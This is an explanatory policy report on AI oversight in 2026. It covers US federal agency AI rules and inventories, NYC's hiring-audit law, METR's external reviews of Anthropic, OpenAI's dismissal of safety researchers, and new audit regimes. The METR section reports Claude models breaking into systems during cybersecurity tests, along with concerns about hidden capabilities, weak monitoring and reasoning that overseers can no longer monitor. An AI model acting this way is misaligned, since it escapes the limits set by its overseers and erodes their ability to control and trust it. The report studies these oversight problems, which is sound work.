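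M-26-04 directs agencies to make relevant requirements "material" to payment, so that they can terminate the contract for default if a supplier refuses to correct a violation. This gives agencies a way to enforce corrections. M-25-22 spells out no comparable remedy for a supplier that refuses to roll back a faulty version, though an agency could write one into the contract itself. Violations of M-26-04 are hard to identify because it sets no test or pass mark for neutrality. Two officials could disagree about whether the same answer about immigration favours an ideology. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

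### What agencies did at the deadline

Agencies list their applications of AI, called "use cases", in public inventories. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also tells them to report waivers. According to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), the combined inventory for 2025 contains 3,611 use cases, of which agencies classed 445 as high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of these.

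The 445 include plans, pilots and retired systems as well as systems in operation. The inventory leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Totals depend heavily on how agencies count. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA went from 18 use cases to 425 mainly because it began to include research projects.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), published 12 days after the deadline, found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Outsiders therefore couldn't verify compliance for most of the systems the rule was written for. A blank entry doesn't prove that an agency skipped the practice, and some agencies may have completed the work later, because they had been publishing their entries since January.

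For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the deadline. The table combines its findings with later inventories and inspectors' reports.

| Agency | What happened to high-impact uses | Evidence and its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Paused or stopped any use that fell short | Spokesperson's statement, with no number |
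| Veterans Affairs | Completed the entries for 90 deployed uses. Retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment | Its own inventory |
| State | Retired one pilot. Two other uses had no information about appeals | Its own inventory |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled one use as not high-impact. Its one deployed high-impact use didn't yet meet every requirement | Its own inventory |
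| Energy | Relabelled two uses of Microsoft's Copilot | Its own inventory, without comment |
| Homeland Security | Missed the deadline. By late July it had retired three uses, relabelled others and moved one back to a pilot | Its own inventory, with few reasons |
| Justice | Missed the deadline. In January, the FBI had completed no requirements for its nine deployed uses | January inventory, with no update when FedScoop reported |
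| Agriculture | Didn't implement the practices by the deadline | Inspector general |
| Internal Revenue Service (IRS) | Two of five deployed uses had no documented impact assessment | Inspector general, small selection |

These accounts identify nine high-impact uses that agencies retired or moved back to an earlier stage, about 2% of the 445. The true number is probably higher, because Labor didn't say how many it stopped. M-25-21 may not have caused all nine, since agencies also abandon software that is expensive or doesn't work.

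The best evidence that the deadline changed something comes from Veterans Affairs, which took four AI uses out of deployment and completed the records for the other 90. Those 90 included tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, so switching them all off could also have harmed patients. If the records are accurate, the rule may be working well.

Agencies' statements didn't always match their records. A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact use of AI had proper safeguards, but NASA's inventory listed monitoring for that use as still in progress and its independent review as incomplete.

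Inspectors' findings are more reliable than an agency's account of itself. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) describes a review of five systems that help the IRS select its workload. Two impact assessments were missing, and four of the five systems had no record of data quality tests, though staff said they had checked the data. The IRS agreed to finish its assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline for stopping any system without one. MeriTalk's *USDA AI Systems Lack Key Cybersecurity Controls, OIG Finds* reports that 73 of 82 AI uses at the Department of Agriculture lacked the security authorisation that the department requires for every IT system.

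### Homeland Security's revisions

The Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) AI inventory shows how hard it is to tell whether an agency has corrected an AI system or only relabelled it. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that DHS's late update listed Hurricane Score as retired. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used the tool since 2019 to score people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. ICE also retired a tool that screened job applicants' résumés, about half a year after deploying it.

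Both withdrawals affected systems that could seriously harm people, and both came after M-25-21's deadline. But DHS gave no reason for either, so it is unclear whether the rule played a part. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that Hurricane Score hadn't helped ICE as intended.

Other revisions removed information without clearly changing what was in use. ICE moved a licence plate reader that had been operational since September 2025 back to "pilot", which can exempt it from the minimum practices, and deleted its safeguard entries. Customs and Border Protection relabelled an identity tool for travellers as not high-impact, gave no justification, and erased safeguard information it had already supplied. DHS explained one of its other downgrades, and it raised a Transportation Security Administration screening tool to high-impact. But that tool had gone live in June, and DHS listed an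 appeal process as "not applicable", although a wrong result could cause someone to miss a flight or be detained.

DHS had been short of money and staff during a long partial government shutdown. That might excuse a late spreadsheet, but it is a weaker excuse for keeping systems in use, because the rule required agencies to stop using them if the safeguards weren't ready. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) concluded in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

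### The easiest way out

The combined inventory lists 110 uses that M-25-21 presumes to be high-impact but that agencies decided were not. FedScoop found only one waiver in use, at the Los Alamos laboratory, where the Department of Energy had waived the independent review of a document search tool, although it did not class the tool as high-impact.

The difference is probably because deciding that a use isn't high-impact takes less work than a waiver and removes all seven practices at once. For a waiver, the Chief AI Officer must write a risk assessment, notify OMB within 30 days and recertify the decision every year. For a decision that a use isn't high-impact, an official gives the Chief AI Officer written reasons, which the officer passes to OMB only on request. The agency is supposed to publish a summary in either case.

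Most of the argument is about the words "principal basis". The Biden administration's rules covered AI that controlled or significantly influenced an outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that agencies had downgraded 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, agencies said the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Agencies also moved eight uses into the risky category and kept 85% of the uses that were there in 2024, so they didn't relabel everything they could.

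Wirtschafter called the new definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI was part of the decision at all. Her test is clearer, but it would also cover trivial uses, such as software that puts case files in alphabetical order. M-25-21 is worded slightly more broadly than some agencies read it, because it refers to "a" principal basis, and a decision can have more than one.

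In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, gave its own interpretation of "high-impact" AI. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, AI may summarise and help screen applications without being high-impact if an official independently reviews the underlying record. If officials merely approve the AI's output, the use is high-impact.

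This distinction is sensible but hard to check. Suppose AI summarises 500 applications, and an official reads 20 in full and rejects the other 480 after reading only their summaries. By OPM's test, the use is high-impact for those 480 people. Yet the file may show only that an official approved every decision. The agency itself also decides whether the review was independent.

### Grok

The inventory leaves out the Pentagon, which was involved in both of the government's most disputed AI purchases. One was of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in posts on X. xAI apologised, removed posts and changed the chatbot's instructions. Within a week, the Pentagon awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

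Public Citizen and other campaign groups asked OMB to bar Grok from government, arguing that the chatbot's record violated the administration's own demand for truthful and neutral AI. In September 2025, the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for other agencies, still offered Grok across the government for 42 cents per agency. It said the deal would widen access to advanced AI. In January 2026, during an international outcry over Grok's sexualised images of real people, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the chatbot would also run on the Pentagon's networks.

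M-26-04 was issued too late to cover the original agreement, but it does cover orders that civilian agencies placed after 11 December 2025. Even if it had applied in July, xAI would probably not have lost a contract, because an agency can terminate for default when a supplier refuses to correct a violation, and xAI corrected this one. Giving suppliers a chance to repair a fault is reasonable, but a buyer can also consider how often faults occur and how the supplier tests its changes. M-26-04 allows agencies to ask about such testing but does not require them to. At a price of 42 cents, agencies also have almost no financial reason to hesitate before buying.

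### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's terms, which ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose.

Anthropic argued that current models weren't reliable enough to control such weapons and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon replied that it didn't intend to do either, but that a private company shouldn't decide how the armed forces use a tool they have bought. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. The dispute was separate from the export-control order that forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June.

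The Pentagon's concern is legitimate. A commander can't plan around a tool whose supplier may object halfway through an operation, and voters can remove a government but not a software company's management. But a buyer who dislikes a supplier's terms can normally buy elsewhere. The order went much further by making civilian agencies give up Claude because of a disagreement about surveillance and weapons. Government Executive found 25 mentions of Claude in the civilian inventory, most of them at the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services.

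Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Neither ruling was a final judgment.

The order also showed why protection against lock-in matters. An agency that built its software around one model would have to rebuild that software, while an agency that could swap models would lose much less. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) quotes Katie Noyes, the FBI's Chief AI Officer, describing this flexibility in the bureau's systems: "we can plug and play". The same flexibility helps an agency leave an unsafe supplier, and helps the government drop one whose restrictions it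 dislikes.

A supplier's terms are an imperfect safeguard because the supplier may not see how a customer uses its model. According to Wall Street Journal reports cited by Brookings, the US military used Claude through a contract with Palantir in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

If the Pentagon can have those terms removed, more depends on its own controls. M-25-21's duty to stop doesn't apply to national security systems, so the department relies on its separate policy for responsible AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report, found that the office in charge of that policy had problems with staffing and with coordination across the department. GAO recommended defining who is responsible for what in the forum meant to resolve such issues, and how often the forum should meet.

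## Audits: New York City's hiring-tool law and outside reviews of AI developers

GAO and the inspectors general can examine a federal agency without its consent. In the private sector, the organisation being examined usually picks the examiner and decides what to do about the findings. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but an employer may keep using a tool that performs badly in its audit. AI developers have begun to let outside researchers study their models and internal records, on terms the developers negotiate. The best-documented of these reviews, by the non-profit METR, changed what Anthropic publishes and helped to uncover a break-in, but are not known to have changed a release.

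### What Local Law 144 requires

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes it as one of the first laws in the world to require an independent bias audit of any algorithmic system. The law covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or promotion, if it replaces or "substantially" assists human judgement.

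An employer that uses such a tool has three main duties, which N'dure, in *NYC Local Law 144*, sets out:

- It must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year.
- It must post a summary of the results on its website.
- It must tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least 10 business days before using it on them.

The notice must also explain how to ask for another selection process, though the employer doesn't have to provide one. Penalties start at $500 for a first violation and reach $1,500 for later ones.

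The employer is responsible for the audit, but the software's supplier often commissions it, and one of the two pays the auditor. The city's rules exclude auditors who helped to develop, sell or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in either company, but accepting an ordinary audit fee doesn't disqualify an auditor.

The rules give the auditor no right to inspect the software. The required calculations need only a record of who applied, which groups they belonged to and what result the tool gave each of them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, points out that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what further evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

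### Reading an impact ratio

The central figure in these audits is the impact ratio. The auditor divides a group's selection rate by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. In this invented example, the tool decides who gets an interview:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 300 | 105 | 35% | 0.70 |

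If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the overall median. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of sex and race.

Comparing combinations of sex and race can reveal bias that doesn't show up when each is examined separately. Suppose a tool selects 60% of white men and Black women, but only 40% of white women and Black men, and each group has 100 applicants. The overall selection rate is then 50% for men, women, white applicants and Black applicants, so the ratios for sex and for race are all 1.00. But the ratio for white women and for Black men is 0.67, which is 40% divided by 60%.

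US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to act on the result. The employer in the table could post its 0.70 and go on using the tool. But other laws against discrimination still apply, and a rejected candidate's lawyer could use the published ratio as evidence. An employer therefore has a reason to fix a biased tool, but also a reason to argue that Local Law 144 doesn't cover it.

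The public summary must give the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rates and ratios for each group, and the date the employer began using the tool. It doesn't have to report whether the tool picks good employees. Software that chose people at random would get ratios close to 1.00 in a large sample.

The choice of data can also make a tool look fairer than it is. An auditor may pool results from several employers, and an employer may rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own data. Suppose ten employers of equal size use the same tool, which selects half of the men at each. It selects 49% of the women at nine of the employers but only 25% at the tenth. The tenth employer's own ratio is 0.50, but it can publish the pooled ratio of 0.93. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the law also lets an audit leave out certain periods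 if the summary discloses this.

In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data reliability and the range of groups covered among the problems they met in automating these audits. They work for Eticas.ai, an auditing firm that would benefit from stricter rules, but the pooled example shows why data quality matters.

### The 2024 study of 391 employers

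*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of compliance, dates from the law's first year. In the study, 155 student investigators looked for the required disclosures from 391 employers and recorded how easily a job seeker could find and use them. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

The researchers did not conclude from these figures that noncompliance was widespread. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in the decision, counts for more than any other factor, or is used to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. An employer whose recruiters give a score and an interview equal weight can therefore decide that it doesn't need an audit, and outsiders can't see how the recruiters use the score. US federal agencies have similarly used the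 words "principal basis" to remove AI systems from the high-impact category.

An employer with no audit on its website could therefore be using no such software, using software outside the definition, or breaking the law. A student may also have missed a badly placed page. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if only 20 of the 391 employers used tools covered by the law, but 9% if 200 did. The researchers could not tell which figure was closer, because nobody has a list of the employers that use these tools.

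Nearly all the audits that the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with poor results may have dropped or repaired their tools, or decided that the law didn't apply to them. If some employers did drop a biased tool, the law led to a correction that left no public record. The study therefore can't show that the law had no effect, but a regulator can't rely on corrections it can't detect.

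### The audit of the city's enforcement

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of DCWP's enforcement of the law. The audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that, among 32 companies, DCWP had found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases.

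The word "potential" matters because the Comptroller's staff faced the same problem of scope as the students. Even so, the gap between one and 17 suggests that DCWP missed cases it could have found by looking more closely.

The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that DCWP had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Candidates often don't know that software has screened them, so they don't know to complain. An agency that waits for complaints will mostly learn about employers that have disclosed something, and is least likely to catch those that disclose nothing.

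DCWP agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In April 2026, RiskTemplate was still telling readers to expect tougher enforcement. Better complaint handling would help, but DCWP also needs to ask employers which tools they use and what part those tools play in decisions, or it will still have to guess what a missing audit means.

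### METR's October review of Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), one of the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, studies whether people could lose control of advanced AI. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. AI companies give it free access to their models, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. This is a much weaker financial tie than an audit fee, but METR could still lose that access if a company stopped cooperating.

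The October review concerned one chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. In the chapter, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. It makes several claims in support:

- The models probably lack strong abilities that they have kept hidden.
- The misbehaviour Anthropic knows about should do little harm.
- A severe flaw that runs through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice.
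- Monitoring and other controls would probably contain much of the harm if the earlier claims were wrong.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

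Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

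This is weaker support than the headline conclusion suggests. If a model is safe only because it can't yet do much harm, that reassurance ends when a more capable model replaces it. The chapter dealt mainly with Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased model that finished training in July. Going by the dates in The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had finished training at least one newer model by the time the review came out on 20 October.

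### The November assessment of research speed

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR worked with Anthropic's data for about 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. It received test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and research efficiency, staff surveys, and internal documents on research that AI had done by itself. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic refused to supply relevant information. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's account of its access at length.

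METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's own index of test scores had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was less certain, and it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. At those rates, Anthropic would make as much progress in one year as it previously made in about 16 months or three years, respectively.

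METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause of the current acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would be working about 1.2 times as fast as before. People still direct the research, and AI mostly assists them.

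Access to Anthropic's unreleased models raised METR's estimate of the speed-up. Infobae notes that Anthropic had given a lower figure, 1.7, in its system card for Haiku 5.5. An outsider with only the public models would have underestimated the speed-up.

METR was also frank about what it could not establish:

- The 80% estimate is very uncertain, and other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025.
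- Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.
- The index measures tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in general.
- METR saw no bottleneck likely to halt progress within 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work, and it has little confidence in this conclusion.
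- In informal polls, staff put their own speed-up from the newest model at about 12 times. METR gave these answers very little weight, since people had answered quickly and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so most readers can't check the main conclusion. Their agreement allowed METR to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

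Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a serious argument, because METR's worry is that AI is developing too fast. It justifies keeping the evidence from competitors, but it is a poor reason to keep it from a government that can protect secrets. thezvi suggests that Congress ask for the full report and subpoena Anthropic.

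### What the reviews changed

Alongside the assessment, METR published a second review of Anthropic's August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets for AI that speeds up AI research. KSL reports that METR also found that the public report understated the acceleration.

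Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR's finding may have hastened the announcement, but Anthropic had other reasons to examine the question, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and had already planned its own report on the subject.

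An earlier review had a clearer effect on a report's wording. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text along lines the two had discussed.

The most concrete result came from preparing for a review. Anthropic had found the first three of Claude's break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts. Staff noticed the missing transcripts in August while gathering material METR had requested, and found a fourth break-in, from January. Without that request, the January break-in might have stayed undiscovered for much longer. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.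 Automated filters picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and it found no other case as serious.

These reviews are not known to have changed a release. The timing made that unlikely, because METR published its reviews of the August report more than three months after the date the risk assessment covered, and Mythos 5 had been available to customers since June. Anthropic had also dropped its promise to pause if safeguards weren't ready. In his November reply, McCandlish promised new safety and security measures but didn't mention delaying any model. To influence a launch, an auditor needs to see the model beforehand and report to someone willing to delay it.

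Anthropic has since given METR better access, but no say in releases. On 15 October, it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. The October and November reviews began before this arrangement and had separate terms.

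NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic is creating for outside evaluators. METR has the highest, and other evaluators get less. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out a narrow investigation and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at this level while it reviews the weapons chapter of the August report. Evaluators at the two higher levels may publish without approval and publicly dispute redactions. These are improvements, but Anthropic decides who gets which level.

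### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers also depend on employees who will talk to them. News emerged in early October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman had promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators more access.

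Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

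Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked trade secrets. He denied leaking any. In a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the three dismissed researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. They feared that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly, and urged the company to keep working with outside researchers.

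OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also claimed to have uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond anything in their letter. It denied that the firings were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out. In the same statement, quoted in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and agreed with the letter that models must be kept monitorable.

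thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, sympathises with the researchers and reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed them. That is weak evidence, since few outsiders know what the three shared. OpenAI's version is also hard to assess, because the company hasn't described the breach. Parts of both accounts could be true. An employee can break a rule on confidential data while sincerely trying to help an investigator, and a company can enforce such a rule more harshly against people who criticise it.

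Whatever the reason, OpenAI employees who deal with auditors now have cause to be careful, and they may withhold something an auditor needs. The company could reduce this fear by putting in writing what staff may share with each evaluator and who settles doubtful cases. NDTV reports that, days after the dismissals became public, METR proposed that developers allow evaluators to interview staff in private.

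### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* describe four layers of control. The companies monitor their models during training and use, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have their boards review the results.

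The White House announced dates on 3 December, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls, including ones to stop models entering systems unexpectedly |
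| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards. That gives them time to prepare, but a company could also write its standards around whatever its new auditor is likely to approve. The minimum standards apply to the companies' own controls and don't set a minimum for what an auditor must examine.

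Each company chooses and presumably pays its own auditor. The published dates and summaries don't define what the auditor may see, require publication of the findings, or give the auditor or the government the power to stop a release. A critical audit might persuade a board to delay a model, but the board could ignore it.

Trump called the standards "morally binding". El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* said in October that the Accord seemed to have no legal force, and that the new federal task force on AI had no announced role in enforcing it. Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, has pointed to finance as an example of regulators and industry working out risk models together. A company listed on the stock exchange chooses and pays its financial auditor, but the law requires the audit, and investors can read the auditor's opinion. The Accord would be considerably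 more useful if the AI companies published their audits in full.

### California's registry and verification laws

California also regulates auditors, through two laws that Newsom's September order sped up. According to the governor's summary of both laws, published in Random Length News, SB 813, by state senator McNerney, creates a framework for independent organisations that can verify the safety of AI models and systems. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

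A registry can exclude auditors with obvious conflicts of interest, and it lets buyers and courts check an auditor's status. Even a registered auditor still has an incentive to please a client who might hire someone else next year. That incentive depends on who appoints the auditor and whether the auditor can publish a bad result, and the governor's summary doesn't specify either.

The arrangements compare as follows:

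| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays the auditor | What the auditor may see | Can a bad finding stop use or release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | The employer or the tool's supplier | Results by sex, race and ethnicity. No right to inspect the software | No |
| METR's access at Anthropic since October | Anthropic chooses. METR takes no fee | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, with exceptions | Only if Anthropic decides to act |
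| White House Accord | Each company hires its own | No published terms | Only if the company decides to act |
| SB 813 | The governor's summary names nobody | The summary sets no terms | The summary mentions no such power |
| AB 1405 | The state keeps the register. The summary doesn't assign the choice or the cost | The summary sets no terms | The summary mentions no such power |

Newsom appears to consider the two laws insufficient, since on 18 November he recommended that the state set baseline safety standards and require companies to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. An auditor who found a dangerous fault could report it to officials able to act only if the legislature also adopted the proposed shutdown power and required auditors to send their findings to the state.
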